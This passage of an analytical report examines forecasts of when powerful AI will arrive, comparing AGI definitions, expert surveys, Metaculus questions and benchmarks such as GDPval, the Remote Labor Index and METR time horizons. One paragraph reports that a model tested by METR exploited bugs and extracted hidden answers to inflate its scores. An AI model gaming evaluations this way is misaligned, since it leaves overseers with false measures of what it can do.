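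Some of the misses were large. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

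In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research…* (2026), FRI similarly says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

These errors are less independent than they look. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Someone who underestimated that progress would tend to forecast too low on mathematics, coding and revenue together. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. If steady progress takes a score from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress can later take it from 10% to 20%, but he had implicitly expected something closer to 12%. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he chose which forecasts to examine and had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive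 by 2030, though he does report his own mistakes in detail.

Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This matters for powerful AI because its definition covers most economically relevant domains, not just the subjects that are easy to test.

One of the 2023 participants' few checkable forecasts was about mathematics. They estimated the chance that AI would, by 2030, be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or the Collatz conjecture (a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers). The median estimate was 20% among skeptics and 10% among concerned participants. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for a similar achievement. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved a Millennium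 Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, both groups' estimates were too low, and the skeptics' was closer. However, only nine skeptics and eight concerned participants answered, so the result would be weak evidence about which group understands AI better.

The errors matter much less for a forecast about 2100 than for one about 2050, because a forecast already at 90% has little room to rise. Suppose the forecaster with a constant yearly chance of 2.9% decides, after seeing these results, that the true rate is twice as high. The chance of powerful AI by 2100 rises from 90% to 99%, while the chance by 2050 rises from 55% to 80% and the median date moves from 2046 to 2035.

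It is less clear whether the 90% estimate should rise to 99%. Much of the remaining 10% may come from the chance that something such as a major war, strict regulation or an unsolvable technical problem stops AI development for decades. One skeptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that AI seemed likely to stagnate as regulation tightened and companies stopped sharing their research. Eighteen months of rapid progress is good evidence against a near-term technical barrier, but much weaker evidence about what governments will do by 2060. A superforecaster who underestimated AI progress in 2025 therefore has a strong reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but only a modest reason to be more certain that it will arrive this century.

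## How other definitions move the forecast date

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every task 69 years before they could do every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, so forecasts can differ by decades because of wording alone. Knowing what each forecaster had to predict therefore helps when comparing the 90% and 88% with anyone else's figures.

Definitions of advanced AI differ mainly on five points. They may cover only cognitive work or include physical work too, and they may count separate tasks or whole occupations. They also differ in how much of that work AI must master and whether it must match typical workers, experts or the best people in the world. Some also require AI to be cheaper than people as well as better.

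### Five definitions compared

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The definition doesn't exclude physical work. "Most" presumably means more than half, a far lower threshold than the 95% in the 2023 study.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" differently. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer. It has no body, though it can control robots and laboratory equipment. He also expects it to run as millions of copies, working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

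*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a scale instead of a single threshold. "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and "virtuoso" AGI reaches the 99th. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides human intelligence into ten abilities, including mathematics, long-term memory and visual processing. It requires AI to match a well-educated adult in all ten, and doesn't define AGI by the jobs it can do.

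| Definition | Cognitive or physical | What it counts | Share required | Human standard | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 study | Cognitive | "Domains", not defined | More than 95% | "Humans", not specified | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Both, apparently | Economically valuable work | Most | "Humans", not specified | Not mentioned |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Cognitive, plus control of machines by computer | Fields, and projects lasting weeks | Most relevant fields | Nobel Prize winner | No, but speed and number of copies do |
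| Google DeepMind's "competent" AGI | Cognitive | Tasks | Most | Median skilled adult | No |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Cognitive | Ten mental abilities | All ten | Well-educated adult | No |

The definitions have no single order from easiest to hardest to meet. An AI that surpassed Nobel Prize winners in 70% of fields but was poor at the rest might meet Amodei's definition but would fail the 2023 study's. An AI slightly better than the typical worker in 96% of domains would probably meet the study's definition but fall far short of Amodei's.

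Anthropic has predicted powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says it could be more precise and is unlikely to come true. Neither the prediction nor the doubt about it translates directly into a forecast for the 95% threshold.

### Every task or every occupation

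The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, conducted in October 2023, used almost the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 2,778 participants had all published in leading AI journals or conferences.

Some survey respondents forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Others forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* quotes almost identical wording for a single occupation, with the occupation in place of the task. Both groups had to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage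 in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers put the chance that AI could do every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. They put the chance that it could do every occupation at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. Asking about occupations instead of tasks therefore made the forecast date 10 years later at the 10% level and 69 years later at the 50% level.

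AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The 50% date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

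The table shows all four rounds. The 2016 figure for occupations is approximate, because the survey's published summary gave it as about 120 years.

| Round | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To get these dates, analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* If one researcher gives 90% by 2100 and another gives 10%, averaging their probabilities produces a 50% date of 2100, although neither thinks the chance by then is 50%. Dates far in the future are especially sensitive to the choice of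 curve if the answers concern the next few decades.

### Why the gap is partly a framing effect

Logically, the two dates should be close together. If a machine can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, it can do everything a surgeon does, and therefore the surgeon's occupation, unless the occupation contains something that isn't a task. If anything, the task wording seems harder to satisfy, since "every task" could include work that belongs to no occupation.

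Differences between the respondents don't easily explain the gap either. According to *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI*, a LessWrong post, different participants received the two questions, and those asked about occupations also gave much later dates in previous rounds. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so one group should not have been much more pessimistic about AI than the other.

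The remaining explanation is how the questions were presented. Participants in the occupation group forecast the automation of particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, before forecasting the automation of all occupations. Imagining a surgeon at work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't. The questions also differed in substance, because only the task group had to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. Someone who fears a long war or a ban on AI research should give a later date without that assumption. But such fears would have to be very strong to account for 69 years, so this difference probably explains only part of the gap.

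The survey researchers could not fully explain the gap between the answers to the two questions, and according to Portfolio they still couldn't in the latest round. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether respondents really expected people to have AI that was better at everything and then leave it unused for generations. Respondents had no reason to include such a delay, since both questions were about what was feasible.

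*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also treats the 69-year gap as a framing effect. However, it describes the task question as being about AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." If that had been the wording, the gap would be much less surprising, because matching typical people in most professions is far easier than beating everyone in all of them.

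The phrase comes from an older survey of several groups of AI specialists, which Müller and Bostrom (2025) conducted in 2012 and 2013 and describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such AI between 2040 and 2050, and 90% by 2075. A 90% forecast for this century was therefore not new in 2023, at least for a definition that set a lower human standard and covered a smaller share of professions.

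The same effect may have influenced the 2023 study, where a participant who took "domains" to mean tasks could have given a higher figure than one who took it to mean whole careers. After eight weeks of argument, participants were perhaps less easily swayed by the wording than people filling in a questionnaire, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not test other wordings.

### From 95 percent of tasks to a whole job

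The difference between automating tasks and automating whole occupations is clearer when AI can do most tasks but not all of them. Suppose a job has 20 tasks, and AI has an independent 95% chance of being able to do each one. The chance that it can do the whole job is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For a 95% chance of doing the whole job, AI would need about a 99.7% chance on each task.

Independence is a strong assumption. In an invented economy with 100 such jobs, there are 2,000 tasks, and an AI that can do 95% of them fails at 100. The number of complete jobs it can do depends on where those failures fall:

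- If each job contains exactly one of the failures, AI can't do any complete job.
- If the failures are scattered at random, it can do about 36 complete jobs.
- If they are all concentrated in five jobs, it can do the other 95.

An AI's failures would probably cluster in certain jobs to some extent. An AI that can't handle objects will fail at many tasks in plumbing and few in accounting. Clustering brings the share of jobs an AI can do closer to the share of tasks it can do, but an AI that can do 95% of tasks could do 95% of jobs only if all its failures fell in the same 5% of jobs.

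Measuring AI by whole jobs instead of individual tasks can add decades to a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of tasks AI can't do halves every five years and that failures are independent. After AI reaches 95% of tasks, it would take about 21 more years to reach 95% of whole jobs. A participant who read "domains" as occupations, and required AI to do every part of them, would have forecast the later date.

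This arithmetic doesn't explain the gap in the AI Impacts surveys. Both survey questions required complete success, and an AI that can do all 20 tasks in every job can do every job.

### How much the last few percent matter

In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences, asking about several levels of automation in one questionnaire. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports their forecasts for all the tasks that people were then paid to do, including physical ones. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5% of these tasks and would be able to automate 40% in five years and 60% in ten, so it would reach half of them between 2023 and 2028. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate 90% of the tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068.

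Respondents expected AI to be able to do 90% of tasks 25 years after 2018, and 99% another 25 years later. The study's 95% threshold falls between the two. If AI gained the remaining tasks at a steady rate, it would reach 95% around 2057. If the share of tasks it couldn't do shrank by the same proportion each year, it would reach 95% around 2050. These forecasts predate modern language models, so they are weak evidence of when AI will now reach any of the thresholds. But they still show how much later the same people can expect AI to do all the tasks on a list than most of them.

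*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, uses the definition worded most like the 2023 study's. In late 2019, they surveyed machine-learning researchers about AI that could perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. They used an existing database of tasks in American occupations to define which tasks counted, and did not limit them to cognitive ones. The 2023 question has no task list, human standard or baseline year. In aggregate, the researchers gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2060.

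If the yearly chance of arrival were constant, a 50% chance by 2060 would mean about 75% by 2100, which is 15 points below the skeptics' 90%. The gap may reflect more than physical work, because the two groups consisted of different people and the later one had seen what language models could do by 2023. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption of a constant yearly chance.

Gruetzemacher's and Zhang's results show how unreliable such comparisons are. Both surveys concerned roughly 90% of paid work and took place a little over a year apart, yet their 50% dates, 2043 and 2060, differ by 17 years. One of the conferences Gruetzemacher surveyed was devoted to human-level AI, and its attendees gave earlier dates than the other respondents. The two teams also combined their answers differently. So when a change of definition appears to move a date by less than about 20 years, it is worth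 checking whether the same people answered both questions.

### Robotics and the two Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, has two widely quoted questions about general AI. In late July 2026, its question list showed a date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The second question includes a robotics test, so the four-year gap looks like an estimate of how much longer robotics will take.

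The two sets of conditions differ in too many ways for that. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to:

- pass a fairly lenient Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in a text conversation
- resolve ambiguous pronouns in tricky sentences
- do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
- learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*

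The "first general AI system" has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which expert judges try to expose it
- assemble a detailed model car from instructions written for people
- score highly on a broad set of exam questions
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews

The tougher Turing test could account for much of the gap between the two dates. The earlier date might also be delayed because a company builds a system that can meet the easier conditions but never tests it on the old video game. Metaculus would have to ask the harder question both with and without the car task to isolate the effect of robotics.

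Even then, the result would apply to only one assembly task, and an AI that could build the car might still be unable to rewire a house.

### Typical workers, top experts and superhuman researchers

The effect of the human standard is easiest to study when one forecaster gives dates for several standards. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates how much longer it will take to get AI, whether one system or several, that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 50% chance of less than four years and a 75% chance of less than ten.

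Alexander's main reason is that AI has often gone from beginner to expert within a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, AI went from beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. But there is much less training data at the top of the human range. AI's abilities are also uneven, so it might be brilliant at parts of a field while making absurd mistakes in others, and genius in a field such as medicine presumably requires many skills at once. If Alexander is right, replacing the typical worker with the best human in the definition of powerful AI would delay it by years rather than generations.

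Other forecasters set a very high standard for a single kind of work. The AI Futures Project, which builds models of AI progress, began with the "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At that time Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his 50% date from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in August.

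The November update brought a much larger change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a "superhuman AI researcher". An AI company has one when it would rather use only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers working without AI. The 2023 question leaves open whether the humans in the comparison may use AI. All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast among them, gave a 50% chance before 2029.

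Their main reason was a report by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Several simpler calculations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They say they published quickly and may have made errors, but they doubt that any would change the overall conclusion.

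Mowshowitz broadly agrees with the direction of the change but thinks it is too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that some people are overreacting. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

A superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily be powerful AI in the 2023 study's sense, since it might have no knowledge of law, nursing or management. Lifland and colleagues also forecast a broader system, "top-expert-dominating AI", which would be better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Their estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Such an AI would very likely meet the study's definition, so someone who accepts these estimates should give powerful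 AI at least the same chance of arriving by then.

This group gives similar dates for the narrow and broad definitions because they expect AI systems that can do research to build the broader system soon after the narrow one. Someone who thinks AI needs years of experience in each line of work would put the dates much further apart. The definition's effect on the date therefore depends partly on whether the forecaster expects AI to speed up its own development.

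### Which differences still matter in 2100

How much a stricter definition lowers the chance of powerful AI by 2100 depends on how long it delays the arrival date. The forecaster from the previous section gives powerful AI the same chance, just over 2.9%, in every year from 2023. If a stricter definition postpones every possible arrival date by a fixed number of years, this forecaster's chance of powerful AI by 2100 falls as follows.

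| Delay | Example | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19% | 55% | 90% |
| 4 years | Alexander's median gap between 90% of knowledge-work jobs and genius level | 9% | 50% | 89% |
| 25 years | From 90% to 99% of tasks in the 2018 survey | 0% | 6% | 79% |
| 56 years | From every task to every occupation in the 2024 survey | 0% | 0% | 47% |

If the delay is as short as Alexander expects, a higher human standard therefore matters a great deal for a forecast about 2030 but hardly at all for one about 2100. Requiring AI to be cheaper than human workers probably has a similar effect. If an AI did a job at 100 times a worker's wage and its price halved every two years, it would match the wage in just over 13 years. The cost requirement would matter for a 2100 forecast only if prices stopped falling while AI still cost more than workers, or if AI became capable enough only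 near the end of the century.

The share required can matter even by 2100, especially once it approaches 100%. The 95% threshold allows a few exceptions. But if a definition requires every occupation, or every mainly non-physical one as in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, a single occupation that AI never masters would prevent the definition from ever being met. The choice between tasks and occupations matters for the same reason if AI's failures are spread across many jobs. The 56-year gap in the table exaggerates the importance of that choice, though, because much of the gap seems to come from framing.

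The available forecasts don't establish how much it matters whether the definition includes physical work. Including it would make almost no difference to a forecast for 2100 if robots lag behind other AI by about four years, but a large difference if they lag by 40.

Stricter definitions also affect some forecasters more than others. Of the two other people in the previous section who give 90% by 2100, one expects powerful AI early and the other late. If a stricter definition adds a 25-year delay, the first person's forecast falls only to 88%, but the second person's falls to 62%. Many of the skeptics probably expected powerful AI later than the concerned group did, so the two groups' forecasts of 90% and 88% might not have been so close under a much stricter definition.

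## How close measured AI performance is to the threshold

No existing test measures whether AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The 95% refers to the share of domains in which AI does better, not the share of comparisons it wins. AI that beat people 51% of the time in every domain would arguably meet the definition. If it instead won 99% of the time in nine-tenths of the domains and 40% of the time in the rest, it would win 93% of comparisons overall but fall short because it would lead in only 90% of domains.

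Three measures partly show how close AI is to the threshold. OpenAI's GDPval compares AI and human work on single professional tasks, the Remote Labor Index covers whole freelance projects, and METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks AI can complete.

### GDPval and single pieces of work

The test in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers and registered nurses. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They are the ones with the largest total wages in each sector, limited to those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital.

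Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that the professional made in response. An AI model gets the same request and files. Another expert in the occupation then ranks the two unlabeled products. The experts could sometimes guess which product was the AI's, because xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

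On 220 of the tasks, experts rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. They preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's 39.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI has since made an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 points higher on that test than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but this difference doesn't show whether either model beats a professional.

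GDPval has a clear human standard, which is demanding because its experts are probably better than typical workers. Its coverage is much weaker, at 44 occupations, or about 5% of the 831 for which OpenAI calculated total wages. It includes nurses, but only for work they can do on a computer. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds tasks from 36 more occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, but doesn't weight them by their contribution to GDP.

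The requests are also clearer than most real ones. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Win rates also don't measure how serious a mistake is. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing products catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses, but each counts as one loss, the same as a report that lacks a helpful detail.

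GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the experts, who took an average of 404 minutes per task. But the experts needed 109 minutes to check its work. Including the time spent checking and redoing work that wasn't good enough, using GPT-5 made them only 1.12 times as fast as working without it.

### The Remote Labor Index and whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether AI can complete entire freelance jobs. It uses 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, in fields including architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours, and the median price was $200.

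An AI agent receives the brief and the input files for each project. Three evaluators judge whether its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

The best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had 1.7%, or about four projects. Evaluators found that 46% of the agents' work was poor and 36% was incomplete. Failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image creation, report writing and simple data visualization. All of these agents date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about late-2026 models.

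The index tests whether AI can complete a job from brief to finished product, which most GDPval tasks don't. But Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, teamwork and projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring. They acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people on work the index doesn't cover.

### Why GPT-5's two scores were so different

In two papers from October 2025, GPT-5 beat professionals on 39.0% of GDPval comparisons but matched or beat freelancers on only 1.7% of projects. The gap would be wider if both papers counted ties the same way, because the 1.7% includes ties and the 39.0% doesn't.

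Length may explain part of the gap. The average freelance project takes about as long as four GDPval tasks. If GPT-5 had to win four tasks in a row, with an independent 39% chance each time, it would succeed 2.3% of the time, which is close to its 1.7% success rate on the freelance projects. But clients don't usually need work that beats an expert's. Experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing products as bad or catastrophic, which is at most 18% of all its products. If the other 82% were usable, GPT-5 would produce four usable products in a row about 45% of the time. By that standard, length explains much less of the gap.

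The kind of work probably matters more. Many freelance projects involve design, video or 3D models, where an agent has to look at or listen to its work to notice mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to do this. GPT-5 could therefore have scored much higher on a different mix of projects.

### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people need. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and the AI usually finishes much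 sooner.

METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours. Even 80% reliability is too low for many purposes. Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes an estimate that commercial use without human checks requires 95% to 99.9%.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks. But a rough calculation shows how much the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. Suppose a model has even odds of completing a 16-hour task and 4-to-1 odds of completing a four-hour task. On the type of curve METR uses, the odds double each time the task length halves. A 95% chance of success means odds of 19 to 1, which the model would reach on tasks of about 50 minutes. For a 99% chance, the tasks would have to take less than ten minutes.

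The long horizons are also hard to measure. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model often fails. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR therefore called measurements with these tasks unreliable above 16 hours. Its figures for how long the tasks take people also contain errors. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them could reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%.

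Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

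In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The models did worse on work that required judgment. METR's staff asked them to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

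Most of METR's earlier tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other domains can be far shorter. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually. If that ratio still held, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about 10 to 24 minutes for visual computer use.

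The table compares the three measures. It also covers cost and physical work, which the definition of powerful AI leaves out. The last column describes METR's tests before the November update.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR's time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | 44 mostly digital occupations | 23 categories of freelance work | Mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
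| Human standard | Experienced professional | Freelancer who did the project | Skilled person new to the project |
| Unclear instructions | Only in a side experiment | Few, because reviewers checked the briefs | No |
| Reliability | Win rate, with a separate rating of GPT-5's failures | Share of projects completed | 50% and 80% success |
| Cost | Yes, including human checking | Yes, against the freelancer's price | No |
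| Physical work | No | No | No |

### The case that the threshold is near

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) argues that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected. Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, was responding to METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. He concludes that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realized and is improving faster.

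Davidson then considers whether the feedback loop that the concerned group expected, in which AI speeds up AI research, could keep accelerating. Some economists expect this loop to fail because extra researchers, human or artificial, are of little use without more computing power for experiments. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of that view, since the extra labor did speed up progress. He still considers a shortage of computing power plausible later, and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

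For the 95% threshold, the argument also depends on automated researchers soon fixing AI's weaknesses in other kinds of work. Progress has been fast where answers are easy to check. Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year earlier. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works well on such problems. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes years to become clear, as in choosing a research direction or managing people.

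### The case that it is far away

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares METR-style time horizons with records of AI's performance on real work inside AI companies. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on Google research tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure is about 16 minutes, after he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The 80% horizons that forecasters infer from general capability scores are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

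Some of this difference arises because METR's human baseline comes from people who are new to a project. Someone who knows the project well might finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave AI three or four times worse on real work than the inferred horizons imply.

Other evidence from November supports Naam. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organization. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Performance also varies widely within AI research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

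Naam's case is strong on where AI stood in 2026, but weaker on how long it will take to improve. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, AI would close it in 20 months, and at one a year it would take five years. Naam says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. But OpenAI's figures show faster improvement at lower success rates. In March, agents completed 23% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. So at those success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

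The evidence suggests that AI very probably had not reached the threshold by late 2026, but a lag of several years on real work would barely change most forecasts for 2100. A skeptic would need a reason to think AI will be unable to do some kinds of work for many decades to justify a much lower forecast. Neither Davidson's argument nor Naam's data settles whether such work exists, since both mainly concern AI research.

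### What a direct test would need

A test built for the 2023 definition would sample occupations at random from a full list, without favoring digital work. For jobs that mix thinking with physical work, a person could carry out the AI's instructions, so that the test would measure only the AI's decisions.

The sample of domains would have to be fairly large. With 44 domains, AI would need to be ahead in at least 42 to exceed 95%. An AI that was ahead in only 90% of all domains would still exceed 95% in the sample about 17% of the time by luck. With 300 domains, the chance would be well below 1%.

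Each domain would also need many tasks. GDPval's public set has five per occupation. An AI that wins 60% of comparisons in an occupation would win at least three of those five only 68% of the time. If it were that good in all 44 occupations, it would appear ahead in only about 30. With 100 tasks per occupation, it would win most of them about 97% of the time.

The simplest human standard is the typical worker in each field in a stated year, using that year's tools. GDPval's experts are too skilled to represent that worker, and METR's newcomers to a project are probably too slow. Testers would also have to decide in advance whether to count domains equally or weight them by hours or wages. Weighting already affects scores in the Remote Labor Index, where GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects but only 0.8% of the work when weighted by price.

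The test would need a pass mark within each domain as well as the 95% threshold across domains. Winning more than half of the comparisons that aren't ties seems a reasonable minimum, perhaps with a limit on catastrophic errors. Repeated attempts would show whether the AI was consistent. On a test of financial analysis, for example, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The testers would also need to keep the tasks secret and check for cheating.

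Testing 300 domains with 100 tasks each would cost about $13 million at GDPval's average costs of $361 for a human product and $86 for an expert's review. Tasks that need equipment or take weeks would raise the total, but an AI company or a government could easily afford it. The economists' panel could then vote on a published result, though its members would still have to accept the testers' choice of domains, human standard and weights.

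## The objection from physical capabilities

Some skeptics accepted that AI would probably outperform people at mental work this century, but doubted that this would give it much power over the physical world. They argued that AI will probably take longer to develop advanced physical abilities than advanced cognitive ones, and that it would need those physical abilities to accumulate power over resources. Rosenberg and colleagues drew this argument from written comments and three follow-up calls.

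Ash, for example, doubted many extinction scenarios that did not involve a "crazy advancement in robotics", and thought this doubt might come from knowing how hard it is to keep machines running. Flint wrote that very advanced AI would first need a major physical presence in people's lives. Some skeptics went further and thought the necessary advances in robotics were unlikely by 2100.

The objection from physical capabilities does not lower the 90% forecast, because the definition of powerful AI covers only cognitive performance. But it does limit how much a reader can infer from the forecast.

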